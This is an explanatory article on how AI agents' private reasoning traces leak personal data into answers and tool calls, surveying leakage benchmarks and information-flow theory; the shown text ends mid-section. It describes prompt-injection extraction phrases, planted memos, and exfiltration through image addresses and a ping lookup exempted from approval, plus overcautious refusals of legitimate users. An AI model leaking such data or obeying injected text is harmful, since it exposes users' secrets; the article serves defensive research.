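# Keeping an AI agent's private reasoning out of its public actions and outputs

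## What an agent's private reasoning is and where it can escape

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps, using software tools such as a search engine, a mailbox or a booking form. Before it answers or acts, a current model usually writes out what the task requires, which facts are relevant and what to do next. This text is the reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought or scratchpad. Developers train models to write one because models that do so generally do better on hard tasks.

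The trace can also be the most revealing text an agent produces. It may contain a user's medical details, a company's confidential instructions, or a bargaining plan that loses its value once the other side reads it. Outsiders should see little or none of it, but the people responsible for the agent's conduct may want to see all of it, because it can show signs of a mistake or misbehaviour before the agent does any harm.

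Information flow control, an old discipline in computer security, labels data by who may read it and who may have influenced it, and uses those labels to keep secret inputs out of public outputs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, lists applying it to language models as an open research challenge, because a model mixes all its inputs, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which of them a given sentence came from.

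### The restaurant example

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book dinner for two on Friday. The assistant can read the user's calendar and medical profile, which lists a kidney disease and a doctor's advice to eat vegetarian because of it. The assistant may tell the restaurant the user's name, the time and that one meal needs to be vegetarian, but it must not say why.

*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same case, in which a booking agent should share a name or phone number and any dietary restrictions or allergies, but no other health condition. The same assistant should share the diagnosis when it books a kidney specialist, so the diagnosis is harder to protect than a password, which an agent can withhold from everyone.

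This view of privacy is usually called contextual integrity, a name that comes from *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004). It means that information flows only in ways that fit the norms of the setting it belongs to. Whether a flow fits depends on the sender, the receiver, the person the information is about, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. For example, a sentence that is appropriate to send to a clinic may be inappropriate to send to a restaurant.

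Leaks also come in degrees. *AgentSocialBench* (Wang and Jiang, 2026) includes a similar dinner among its test scenarios, in which a health agent has to tell a social agent about dietary needs without revealing the diagnosis behind them. It grades each private fact as not leaked, partially leaked (someone could infer it from a hint) or fully leaked. On that scale, "one vegetarian meal" is not a leak, "vegetarian on her kidney doctor's advice" is at least a partial leak, and "she has kidney disease" is a full leak. Current agents do not reliably prevent leaks. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on workspace tasks and measured leakage rates between 32.5% and 94.4%.

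### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents follow much the same pattern, and for the restaurant booking it would run like this:

1. The software around the model assembles a prompt from the developer's instructions, a description of each available tool and the user's request.
2. The model writes some reasoning ("I need to know whether Friday evening is free") and then a tool call, which is a structured request naming a tool and filling in its arguments.
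3. The software runs the tool, here a calendar lookup, and appends the result to the prompt.
4. The model reads the longer prompt and continues. It fetches the medical profile, reasons that the kidney disease calls for a vegetarian meal and that the restaurant needs to know only about the meal, and then fills in the booking form.
5. Once no further tool call is necessary, the model writes a message to the user, and the loop stops.

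A model's context is everything it can read at a given moment. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model emits a request, and ordinary software carries it out. Before that happens, other software can inspect, change or block the request. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the set of interfaces where this can happen the action boundary, and argues that developers should enforce their rules there and treat the model as untrusted.

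An agent receives the developer's rules, the user's request, the medical profile and whatever text the restaurant's website contains as a single stream of words. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) points out that applications have no reliable way to keep instructions separate from data in that stream.

The reasoning trace is also part of that stream. Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* tells developers to send the model's reasoning back "complete and unmodified" along with each tool result. Codex does something similar. According to Bolin, OpenAI's service returns a short summary of the reasoning and an encrypted copy that the developer cannot read. The Codex software sends the copy back with the next request, and OpenAI's servers can decrypt it for the model. So hiding a trace from the screen does not remove it from the model's input. When the model fills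 in the booking form, the sentence about kidney disease is still in its context.

### Where text leaves the agent

An external channel is any route by which an agent's output reaches someone outside. The answer on the screen is the obvious one, but often it is not the main one. Bolin notes that a software agent's primary output is frequently the code it writes or edits. For the restaurant booking the channels look roughly like this:

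| External channel | In the restaurant example | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | The confirmation that the table is booked | The user, and anyone who shares the chat |
| Email or message | A question about the menu | The restaurant's staff |
| Tool-call arguments | The fields of the booking form, including free-text notes | The booking service and the restaurant, but often not the user |
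| Web addresses and name lookups | The address of a page or image that the agent loads | Whoever runs the server at that address |
| Files and posts | A dinner entry in a shared calendar | Everyone with access to the calendar |
| Logs | A record of each call and its result | Engineers at the companies that run the agent and its tools |

Tool-call arguments deserve more scrutiny than they usually get. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, observe that many interfaces show only the final response or a summary of the action, so a user may never see which values the agent sent. For example, an agent could enter "kidney disease" in the notes field of a booking form, then show the user a confirmation message that doesn't mention it. *Silent Egress* (2026) recorded an agent's network traffic and showed that sensitive information can leave through tool calls even when checks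 on the agent's answer find nothing wrong.

Attacks like the one in the web-address row have worked on real products. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in ChatGPT's Mac app that let an attacker collect all of a user's subsequent conversations. The app loaded an invisible image whose address contained the user's text. In another case, the coding agent Claude Code read secret keys from a file and then ran `ping`, a harmless-looking command that checks whether a server responds. `ping` first looks up the server's name, and the attacker had arranged for the name to include the keys, so the lookup exposed them. Claude Code asked for human approval before many commands that could contact unknown servers, but its developers had exempted `ping`. Neither case involved a reasoning trace, but an image address can carry any text that a model can copy into it.

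*AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark for multi-agent systems, distinguishes external channels from two internal ones: the messages agents pass to each other and the memory they keep between sessions. Internal channels matter because information in them can later reach external ones. If the assistant stores a note about the kidney disease on Friday, the note may be in its context next week when it writes to somebody else.

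### Private data and private reasoning

People use "private reasoning" for two different things, and a protection that works for one may do nothing for the other.

One is sensitive data that appears in the reasoning, such as the diagnosis that the trace repeats from the medical profile. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models repeat such data almost automatically. A model asked whether to share a user's age will typically write down the age while working out the answer. This kind of data at least has a known source, so software can label the profile or search the output for the profile's values.

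The other is the reasoning itself, which can be confidential even with every name and diagnosis removed. Suppose the assistant reasons in its trace that the user would accept a table at nine and pay a deposit, but that it should first ask for seven o'clock and no deposit. A restaurant that read this would offer nine o'clock and ask for the deposit. A filter can't look that sentence up in a database, because the model composed it from the request, the calendar and the restaurant's terms. A trace may also restate the developer's confidential instructions while the model works out how they apply. The developer may also regard the traces as a trade secret. Bolin calls OpenAI's reasoning messages "proprietary", and the encrypted copy keeps them from the developer's own customers.

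Keeping the diagnosis from the restaurant protects the user, while keeping the instructions or the style of reasoning private protects a company from others, including the user.

### How private text gets out

Sometimes the model repeats its private reasoning in its answer by mistake. In one of Green and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model, was asked for the user's age while booking a restaurant table. The model reasoned that the restaurant did not need the age, and it refused to answer. Then it started reasoning again in the part of the output meant for the answer. There it wrote that the user was 41 and that it should refuse because the answer should not include any personal data, and then it refused again.

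Nobody had attacked the model. A marker in the text separates the trace from the answer, and the model has to write that marker in the right place and then keep its reasoning out of what follows. Software that hides everything before the marker does not hide reasoning that comes after it.

An attacker can also extract the reasoning text through prompt injection, which means placing instructions in text that a model will read so that the model follows them against the wishes of the people it works for. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) distinguishes the direct form, in which a malicious user types the instruction into the interface, from the indirect form, in which the attacker hides it in outside content, such as the restaurant's own web page, that the agent retrieves while serving an innocent user. The instruction can be very short. Green and colleagues appended a request to repeat anything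 in the context that began with a typical opening of a reasoning trace, such as "Okay,". A similar request for text beginning "You are a personal assistant" targets the developer's instructions.

Planted text need not look like an attack. Dong and colleagues gave models a routine marketing task, a made-up customer profile and a policy that restricted the use of certain fields. They then added a memo, styled as a launch checklist or an audit requirement, claiming that those fields were mandatory. All five model configurations they tested copied protected values into the tool call in at least one session. The experiment is small (120 sessions) and nothing left the researchers' computers, so it cannot show how common such leaks are in deployed products. It does isolate the weakness well, because the models were allowed to read the fields, the tool was the correct one and the call was valid.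 Ordinary permissions control whether an agent may use a tool, but not which facts it may put into each field. In the restaurant example, the equivalent would be a line on the booking page stating that health regulations require a list of each guest's medical conditions.

Finally, a secret can shape the output without appearing in it. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) gave models a secret word and had them write a story. One model whose word was "lighthouse" never used it, but wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase every evening to check a great lens, and the guesser named the word in the first round. An agent's actions can also give a secret away. Suppose the assistant asks for a table near the restrooms only because of the kidney disease. A search of the form for anything from the profile would find nothing, but an observant waiter might still infer the disease, particularly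 with the vegetarian meal on the same slip.

### Who is entitled to read what

Whether any of this counts as a leak depends on the reader.

The outside recipient, here the restaurant and its booking service, is entitled only to the information the task requires. Bagdasarian and colleagues consider recipients who ask for too much, such as a restaurant that asks about the guest's relationship status, and recipients who lie to get more. In one of their attacks, the recipient claims to need the user's data to save the Earth from an alien invasion, and the agent complies.

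The user has every right to the diagnosis, wherever it appears, but a weaker claim to the rest of the trace, because the rest may include the developer's instructions or facts about other people.

The overseer is a person or system entitled to inspect the agent's reasoning and actions for misbehaviour. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), says overseers need to catch mistakes, unauthorised actions and strategies that nobody sanctioned. It defines monitorability as how well they can do this. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is now common to use another language model as the overseer, or monitor, which reads the agent's actions, its reasoning trace or both.

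These entitlements conflict in the case of the table near the restrooms. The request looks ordinary on the booking form. A monitor that also has the trace may find the line where the model reasoned from the kidney disease to the request, and can stop the form before it is sent. The restaurant must not see that line, but a privacy filter that cleans the trace before the monitor reads it would probably remove it, so the monitor would not see it either.

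## How often private data in the reasoning reaches answers and actions

How much that conflict matters in practice depends on how often private data appears in a reasoning trace and how often it then reaches someone outside. In several of the tests below, about half of all traces contain private data. How much of it gets out varies enormously between models. Leakage from the trace is also hard to measure, because the same data is in the prompt and a model can copy it directly from there.

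### The Leaky Thoughts experiments

Much of the later work builds on *Leaky Thoughts*, in which Green and colleagues tested 13 openly available models. These included ordinary language models, with or without a prompt to think step by step, and reasoning models, which developers train to write a reasoning trace before answering.

The main test is a reconstruction of the *AirGapAgent* benchmark, which had never been released publicly. It has 20 invented user profiles with 26 fields each, such as age, allergies and religious beliefs, and eight scenarios, such as booking a restaurant or a medical appointment. Each of the 4,160 prompts gives the model a profile and a scenario and asks for one field. The scenario determines whether the model should share that field. Usefulness is the share of appropriate fields that the model provides, and privacy is the share of cases in which it leaks nothing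 inappropriate. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, extracted any personal data from the reasoning trace and the answer, and software compared the results with the profile.

Green and colleagues also told the models to put a placeholder in the reasoning wherever a real value would go, but the models rarely did. Six of the eight reasoning models used a placeholder in fewer than 1% of their traces, and the highest rate was 5.4%, for DeepSeek-R1. The share of traces containing real private data ranged from 19% to 78% across the models, with six of the eight between 49% and 55%.

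The placeholder figure somewhat understates how well the models followed instructions, because a trace that never mentions the user's age needs no placeholder for it. About 80% of the traces from s1-32B, the model whose traces revealed the least, contained neither a placeholder nor a real value. The share of traces with real data is the better measure, and it is still about half for most models.

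Another test, AgentDAM, is closer to real agent work. The model operates simulated shopping, Reddit and GitLab websites for up to ten steps, and a judge model checks whether its actions reveal private data. Reasoning models leaked private data in 5% to 16% of tasks, and ordinary models from the same families in 4% to 27%. Most reasoning models did slightly better than their ordinary relatives on this test, but several did worse on the profile test, so training a model to reason doesn't reliably make it better or worse at protecting private data. On the profile test, the reasoning model s1.1-32B scored 68% on privacy, against 95% for the ordinary Qwen model of the same size.

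### What longer reasoning does

To test whether longer thinking helps, Green and colleagues forced three reasoning models to write traces of a fixed length. When a model ended its trace early, the software replaced the end marker with a phrase such as "But, wait," to make it continue.

Lengthening the reasoning from 175 to 1,050 tokens (words or pieces of words) made the answers 9.85 percentage points more private on average, but the share of traces containing at least one private field rose by 12.35 points. Two of the three models also became less useful, by 7.8 and 3.5 points. Green and colleagues think that each "wait" leads the model to reconsider and share less of everything, including data it should share. If so, the gain in privacy came from greater caution rather than a better understanding of the setting. In the restaurant example, a longer trace would probably mention the kidney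 disease more often, while the booking form would be less likely to mention it and might also omit the vegetarian meal.

Switching the reasoning off is not free either. It cost the three models 10.75 points of usefulness on average.

The length of a model's reasoning may affect leakage less than whether it reasons at all. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (Ahrend, Eder and colleagues, 2026) capped the reasoning of five models at limits between zero and 1,035 tokens and counted leaks in the trace and the answer together. For most models, leakage jumped as soon as they could reason at all and then stayed roughly level. The exception was OpenAI's o3, whose rate climbed from almost nothing to 53% as the limit rose. The researchers attributed this to short limits cutting off its responses.

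The study's main result needs more caution. Asking six models to think step by step raised the average leakage rate from 52.3% to 86.3%. But the prompts included a direct request for the private value, and only the step-by-step version also required a final answer in a fixed format. Some of the 34-point rise may come from this difference in wording.

### From the trace into the answer

Green and colleagues measured how often reasoning accidentally spills into answers by searching the answers for phrases that usually open a reasoning trace. On average, 5.55% of answers contained spilled reasoning, with rates of 6.0% for DeepSeek-R1 and 26.4% for s1-32B. These figures include spilled reasoning with nothing private in it, so the rate for private data must be lower.

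The numbers are higher under attack. The researchers compared two short injected instructions, one asking the model to repeat its reasoning and the other asking it to repeat the developer's instructions, which contained the user's profile. On average, the reasoning yielded at least one private field that the developer's instructions did not in 24.7% of cases, and in 49.5% for s1.1-32B. These percentages measure how much an attacker gains by also targeting the reasoning, not the attack's overall success rate.

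Green and colleagues tried to keep private data out of answers by stopping each model at the end of its reasoning, replacing every private value in the trace with a placeholder and then letting the model write its answer. Privacy rose by only 3.13 points on average, and usefulness fell by 8.13. For DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and s1-32B, privacy did not change.

A follow-up experiment explains the result for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The researchers put different versions of a fact in the prompt and the trace, such as "Female" and "Woman", and checked which the model used in its answer. Most models favoured the version in the prompt, and these two did so most consistently. So a model can include the diagnosis in its answer without taking it from the trace, and a defence that cleans only the trace leaves the copy in the prompt available to the model.

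### Secrets that stay in the trace

Many leaks stay in the trace. In an example from *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* (Das, Chintha and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B repeats an employee's name, ID number and email address in its trace but leaves all three out of the public announcement it is writing. This is harmless only if no outsider can read the trace, but some products display traces and many companies log them.

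Passwords make testing simple because software can search for the exact string. In *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information*, Sam, Robey and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 scenarios in which the developer's instructions contain a secret and a password. The model may reveal the secret only to a user who supplies the password, and it must never reveal the password itself.

None of the closed models from OpenAI and Google gave away a password in their final answers, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro revealed the secret without being given one, in 0.2% of cases. But these models also refused some users needlessly. GPT-4o turned away about one in six users who had supplied the right password. Small open models leaked much more often. Qwen-3 4B gave the password away in 36% of answers, and the larger Qwen-3 14B did so in 4.6%.

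Sam and colleagues found that the reasoning traces leaked more than the answers, often containing the password or the secret even when the answer did not. This was also true of the summaries that Google provides of Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning, so shortening a trace evidently does not make it safe to display. In one example, a user asks for a campfire story but has forgotten the password. The summary includes both the story's name and the password, "EnchantedEvening", and Gemini then refuses the request. A user who could see the summary could copy the password and ask again.

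The most recent study, *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, November 2026), tests whether openly available models disclose other people's records. Each model's instructions contained three invented personal records, one for the logged-in user and two for others. A rule allowed the model to give data only to the person it concerned. The user then tried to get someone else's data, for example by asking directly, giving a wrong social security number and asking for a correction, or requesting a summary of all the records. Each model received 630 such requests, and software searched the replies for identifying details.

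| Model, with reasoning switched on | Replies with a protected record in the answer | Replies with a protected record only in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 79% | 7% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 75% | 13% |
| Apertus 70B | 51% | 20% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42% | 22% |
| Qwen3 32B | 23% | 27% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | about 0% | 49% |
| Gemma 4 12B | about 0% | 16% |
| Gemma 4 31B | about 0% | 3% |

A low figure in the right-hand column, which runs from 3% to 49%, doesn't necessarily mean that a model keeps records private. Apertus 8B scores only 7% because it usually reveals the record in its answer as well as in its reasoning. Olmo 3.1 32B Think has the highest figure, but its answers almost never reveal a record. Somebody who audited only the answers would rate it as highly as Gemma 4 31B, although it exposes a record in its reasoning in half of its replies.

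Reasoning can also reduce leaks in a model's answers while increasing leaks in its output as a whole. With reasoning, Qwen3 8B leaked private data in 42% of its answers, down from 55% without it, but 65% of its replies exposed a record when the reasoning trace is included.

One of Otroshi Shahreza's follow-up tests comes closest to isolating the trace as a source of leaks. It used conversations in which the model had refused a request but repeated the record in its reasoning. The software then removed the other people's records from the instructions, leaving the only copy in the trace, which stayed in the conversation. When the user asked what the model had found, Olmo 3 7B Think repeated part of the record in 8 of 57 conversations, and Apertus 8B did so in 2 of 22. The other five models together did so in 2 of 398. These low rates are encouraging because agents routinely keep earlier reasoning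 in context, but the user only asked politely, and an injected instruction might extract more.

Systems made of several agents show a similar gap between internal text and final output. In *AgentLeak*, private data that the task did not require appeared in 27.2% of final outputs and 68.8% of the messages between agents. In about 42% of runs it appeared only inside the system, where a check on the output would miss it. *AgentLeak* tested fairly old models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Messages between agents are not reasoning traces, but neither is written for an outside reader.

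### Conclusions that the model works out for itself

In all of these tests, the secret appears somewhere in the prompt. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looks at secrets that a model has to infer. In one example, an agent preparing an expense report finds a restaurant charge, a calendar entry for the lunch, a contact card showing that the guest recruits for a competitor, and a web search about non-compete clauses. No single item reveals that the user is looking for another job, but an agent that puts them together may infer this and mention it in the report, which goes to the user's manager.

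The benchmark contains 1,000 invented tasks of this type. The agent can always finish the task without stating the sensitive conclusion, and a judge model decides whether the text states or clearly implies it. Qiao and colleagues have since revised the study to include newer models. They ran four models (Qwen3-32B, GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash) with reasoning on and off. Reasoning slightly reduced the share of answers that leaked the conclusion, from 89.4% to 81.4%.

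They then compared each trace with its answer, for 4,000 pairs in all. The conclusion appeared in both texts in 2,855 pairs, only in the trace in 440, only in the answer in 402, and in neither in 303. The answer contained the conclusion in 87% of the pairs where the trace did, and in 57% of the pairs where the trace did not. A filter that checked only the traces, and allowed every answer whose trace did not contain the conclusion, would therefore miss the 402 answers that contained it anyway.

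The exact split is less certain than the totals. In a manual check of part of the benchmark, people agreed with the judge's decisions on task completion and leakage about 90% of the time. The trace-only and answer-only groups each make up about a tenth of the pairs, so judging errors could account for some of them. The overall rates are very high partly because every task gives the model the pieces of a secret, so they do not measure how often leakage happens in everyday use.

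### Why models write secrets down, and why answers leak

Green and colleagues read and labelled 200 outputs, half with a leak in the trace and half with a leak in the answer. In the traces, the model recalled the value it had been asked about while deciding whether to share it in 74.8% of cases. Green and colleagues compare this to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant. Another 16.5% of cases involved several values at once, and in 6.8% the model referred to the user by name.

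Firmer instructions do not reliably reduce leaks. Das and colleagues cut leaks substantially with detailed privacy prompts, which worked best on stronger models, and with training, which weaker models needed. But when Otroshi Shahreza added a rule against repeating personal data in the reasoning, it did not significantly reduce trace-only leaks in any model tested, and in Olmo 3 7B Think they rose from 13% to 17%. The same model also repeated other people's records in 32% of replies to a question about a form's deadline, which had nothing to do with anybody's data, compared with 7% or less for the other models. So most models recall a value because someone asked about it, but at least one sometimes recites whatever is in its context.

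Green and colleagues also propose that models confuse where the reasoning ends and the answer begins, as in DeepSeek-R1's reply about the user's age. This confusion explains the accidental spills, but it accounted for only 9.4% of the answer leaks they labelled. The most common cause, at 39.8%, was the model misjudging what the situation called for. In 15.6% it decided that the field was less sensitive than others, and in 10.9% it trusted whoever was asking. These shares are rough, because the researchers did the labelling themselves and used 100 examples of each type. Still, they suggest that most answer leaks would remain even if the reasoning were perfectly separated from the answer.

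### What the counts miss

Most of these studies count only secrets that are stated explicitly. Ahrend and colleagues look for exact matches, as do Sam and colleagues. The AgentDAM judge would also count "antihistamine" as revealing a medicine against itching, but it ignores indirect references. A request for a table near the restrooms would probably pass all of these checks. Even a one-word answer can leak private data. With reasoning switched off, Apertus correctly answered 93% of yes-or-no questions about another person's diagnosis, and a search for identifying details does not flag a "yes".

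Automatic judges also miss some secrets that appear in plain text. When Ahrend and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini to detect leaks, it caught about half of them. Traces seem particularly hard to judge. Otroshi Shahreza compared two judge models with the software check. The judges agreed with the check on about 95% of answers but only 85% and 74% of traces, partly because they counted mentions that the check skips on purpose.

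None of the studies measures how often agents leak private reasoning that has no database entry to match, such as a bargaining plan or a company's way of reasoning. Evidence on actions is also limited. AgentDAM checks them, but the password and record tests involve only conversation, and Qiao and colleagues leave out tool-call logs. *AgentLeak* can record tool arguments, but its large-scale results cover only final outputs, messages between agents and shared memory.

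The studies also cover models unevenly. Green and colleagues used open models from 2025 or earlier, partly because many closed models do not expose their raw traces. Sam and colleagues had no access to the traces of o3 and o4-mini, and Qiao and colleagues had to leave GPT-5.4 out of their trace comparison for the same reason. Newer models vary widely in how much they leak. Gemma 4 31B kept nearly every record out of both its answers and its traces, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash revealed the sensitive conclusion in about 80% of their answers in Qiao and colleagues' tests, even with reasoning on. Outside researchers can measure how much private data the leading closed models reveal in their answers, but only the companies can measure how much is in the raw traces.

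## What labels and noninterference can promise

Tests like these can show that a secret leaked, but not that nothing leaked. Alpay and Alpay (2026) acknowledge this limit in *AgentSecBench*, where they plant a recognisable string in data that an agent must not reveal and then search the agent's reply for it.

A stronger promise requires a definition of "nothing leaked" that covers hints about the private reasoning as well as copies of it. Computer scientists have worked on such definitions since the early 1970s.

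### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data without the program passing that data to the program's owner. Controlling which files the program may open does not solve the problem, because the program needs the data to do its job. The restaurant assistant, for example, has to read the medical profile to order the right meal. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, point out that access control restricts the release of information but not what happens to it afterwards.

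Lampson listed ways a program could leak data to its owner. It could save the data until the owner next called it, write it to a file or send it in a message. An operating system can block most of these routes once its designers have found them. The bill for using the program is harder to secure, because the owner has to receive a copy and the program can encode data in the amounts. Lampson thought that a strict format could cut this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but that eliminating it would take much more drastic measures.

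The program could also vary how much it computed and how often it used the disk, so that another program on the same machine could detect the changes in speed. Lampson used the term "covert channels" for routes like this, which nobody designed to carry information. Even if the signal is very faint, a suitable code will eventually get the data through.

An agent can leak information through the same kinds of channels. The booking form resembles the bill, since the restaurant must receive it and the agent chooses the values. Response time is a covert channel. If the assistant reasons for longer when a user has a complicated medical profile, the booking site can measure the delay between loading the page and receiving the form. Sabelfeld and Myers add other channels, such as whether a program finishes and how much electricity it uses. They conclude that a confidentiality guarantee holds only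 under a particular model of what an attacker can observe. For example, a proof that the form's text leaks nothing does not rule out a leak through its timing.

Lampson's remedy was to let the customer determine everything that goes into such channels. The customer would work out the bill from a published price list, and the operating system would slow the program down or add pointless disk reads to hide its real activity. Since this could use a lot of computing resources, Lampson also suggested a less demanding option of limiting how much a channel can carry and accepting whatever still leaks.

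### Labels and how they combine

*Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) gave a mathematical model of security for military computers that held documents at several levels of secrecy. Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (MITRE, 1977) restates the model's two core rules. A program may read data only at or below its own level, and it may write only to places at or above that level. Information can then move only upwards, even if the program is malicious. With two levels, public and secret, a program cleared to read the medical profile could not write to a public booking form.

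Biba's subject was integrity, or whether a system still behaves as its creator intended. His MITRE report compares threats to a computer with threats to a person. A knife attack is direct, while poison hidden in food is indirect because the victim eats it voluntarily. A false legal notice on the restaurant's website is also an indirect threat, because the agent fetches and reads it while doing an honest task. The best-known version of Biba's policy reverses the two secrecy rules, so a trusted program may not read less trusted data, and a less trusted program may not alter trusted data.

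Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, generalised levels of secrecy to labels of any kind. Her model needs a set of labels, a rule for which flows to permit and a way to label a combination. Write A → B if information labelled A may flow to a place labelled B. The rule has to be an order, which means three things:

- A → A, because copying data to where it already is reveals nothing.
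- If A → B and B → C, then A → C. Otherwise a program could get round a ban on the direct flow by going through B.
- If A → B and B → A, then A and B are the same label, since anything in one could move to the other.

The join of two labels A and B, written A ⊕ B, is the label for anything made from data labeled A and data labeled B. It must be at least as restrictive as each of them, so A → A ⊕ B and B → A ⊕ B. It must also be no more restrictive than necessary, so if A → C and B → C, then A ⊕ B → C. A finite set of labels forms a lattice if it has such an order, a join for every pair, and a least restrictive label at the bottom. Information can flow from any label to the one at the top, but not from the top to a lower label.

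Some labels cannot be ranked against each other. Denning's example is a system with medical, financial and criminal records. Medical data may flow into a file marked "medical and financial", but not into one marked only "financial". *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that suits agents, in which a label is the set of people who may read something. Data may flow to a label with fewer readers if all of them were already allowed to read it. The join of two labels is the overlap between their sets, because only people who may read both sources may read something made from both.

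For the restaurant booking, the labels might be:

| Information | Who may read it |
|---|---|
| The request for dinner on Friday | User, partner, restaurant |
| The calendar | User, partner |
| The medical profile | User, clinic |
| Anything made from the request and the calendar | User, partner |
| Anything made from all three | User |

A reasoning trace that draws on all three sources gets the last label, and so does any sentence derived from it. The restaurant is not in that set, so under the rules the agent can't send it even the words "one vegetarian meal". The agent also can't tell the restaurant that Friday suits the user, because that fact comes from the calendar.

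Integrity labels list everyone who may have influenced a piece of data, and the join of two labels is the union of their lists. The label on a plan based on the user's request and the restaurant's website therefore includes both the user and whoever wrote the website.

### Explicit and implicit flows

Labels are only as good as the method for deciding which data influenced which. Four lines of pseudocode show the difficulty:

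```
table = "anywhere"
notes = diagnosis                      # explicit flow
if diagnosis == "kidney disease":
    table = "near the restrooms"       # implicit flow
```

The second line copies the diagnosis into the notes field, so a program that passes labels along with copied data will catch the copy. The last line contains no medical data, but it reveals the diagnosis because the program runs that line only for people with kidney disease.

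Denning pointed out that an implicit flow happens whether or not the program runs the conditional line. If the table is still "anywhere" at the end, a reader who knows the code learns that the user does not have kidney disease. Software that checks labels only when a value changes would miss this flow, because the value never changed.

Implicit flows can carry more than a yes or no. *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis* gives an example that reveals a secret number without copying it. The program takes a row of zeros and uses the secret number to choose which zero to change to a 1. It then checks each position in turn and reports where the 1 is.

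One solution is to analyse the code before running it. Denning and Denning's *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* describes a procedure that can prove that a program's public results do not depend on its confidential input, and is simple enough to include in most compilers. Sabelfeld and Myers explain why this can be more precise than checking labels during a run. The analysis covers both branches of every "if" and can establish that neither changes a public value. A check during a run covers only the branch the program takes, so to be safe it has to treat everything after the branch as secret, and the labels rise until the results are too restricted to use.

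This solution does not work for a language model. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, observe that an agent has no fixed program to analyse, because it in effect writes a new one for each task. When the model decides to ask for a table near the restrooms, there is no "if" statement for a compiler to find. Developers can still analyse the ordinary software around the model, or the code that some agents write as a plan before they act.

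### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined security by what an observer sees, which avoids tracing each flow inside the system. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. This means that if the first group's commands were deleted from the full history and the system were run again, the second group's outputs would be exactly the same. For example, a policy might forbid anyone's commands on a certain file from interfering with a particular user. If the file did not exist at the start, the system must always tell that user that the file does not exist, even after someone else has created it.

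For a program that turns inputs into outputs, the usual test compares two runs that differ only in the secret. A language model needs a version that allows for chance, because it can give different answers to the same prompt. Let x be the public input, and let h and h′ be any two values of the secret. Noninterference then requires, for every possible output,

P(output | x, h) = P(output | x, h′)

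Noninterference requires that changing the secret not change the probability of anything the observer can see. Suppose a user asks an assistant to book dinner on Friday. If the assistant requests a table near the restrooms 60% of the time when the user's profile lists kidney disease and 10% of the time when it lists no illness, it violates this condition. A restaurant that receives such a request should multiply its odds that the user has kidney disease rather than no illness by six.

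The condition has to cover probabilities, not just the list of possible outputs. Sabelfeld and Myers show this with a program that sometimes prints a secret four-digit PIN and otherwise prints a random four-digit number. Every number is a possible output whatever the PIN is. But if the program prints the real PIN one time in ten, that number comes up about 10% of the time and every other number less than 0.01% of the time, so anyone who can run the program repeatedly will soon learn the PIN.

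Noninterference covers every kind of hint the observer can see, so it is far stronger than a search for secrets in the output, but it is also much harder to establish. A single booking form cannot show a violation, because the violation is a difference between that form and the one another profile would have produced. Sabelfeld and Myers note that confidentiality depends on all of a program's possible runs, and that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has it. Sampling an agent's outputs for two profiles may reveal a difference, but finding none in a thousand samples does not rule out a small one.

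Training the model to keep secrets does not close this gap. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a rule learned in training holds only with some probability, which depends on the input. If a safeguard works 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the inputs that make it fail.

Keeping the secret away from the model and from everything else that affects the output gives exact noninterference. An assistant that never receives the medical profile cannot reveal it, but also cannot use it to order the vegetarian meal. Costa and colleagues consider noninterference too strict for agents, because in practice an agent that had read anything secret could no longer use any tool with publicly visible effects. They settle for explicit secrecy, a weaker guarantee that rules out explicit flows but not implicit ones.

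Even perfect noninterference does not prevent someone from inferring a secret from information they were allowed to have, a case Goguen and Meseguer exclude. In the expense-report example, every item might carry a label that lets the manager read it. An agent could then combine the items and report the employee's job search without breaking any rule, because nobody labelled the conclusion.

### The reasoning trace as the secret

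So far the secret has been data that the agent reads. A company that regards its model's reasoning as a trade secret may want to treat the trace itself as h. Suppose that everything else the model reads is a public question x. Noninterference then becomes a replacement test:

1. Give the model the question and let it write its trace.
2. Stop it before it answers, and either swap the trace for a different one or delete it.
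3. Let the model answer, and repeat this often enough to compare the distributions of answers.

The trace does not influence the answer if, for any two traces r and r′,

P(answer | x, trace set to r) = P(answer | x, trace set to r′)

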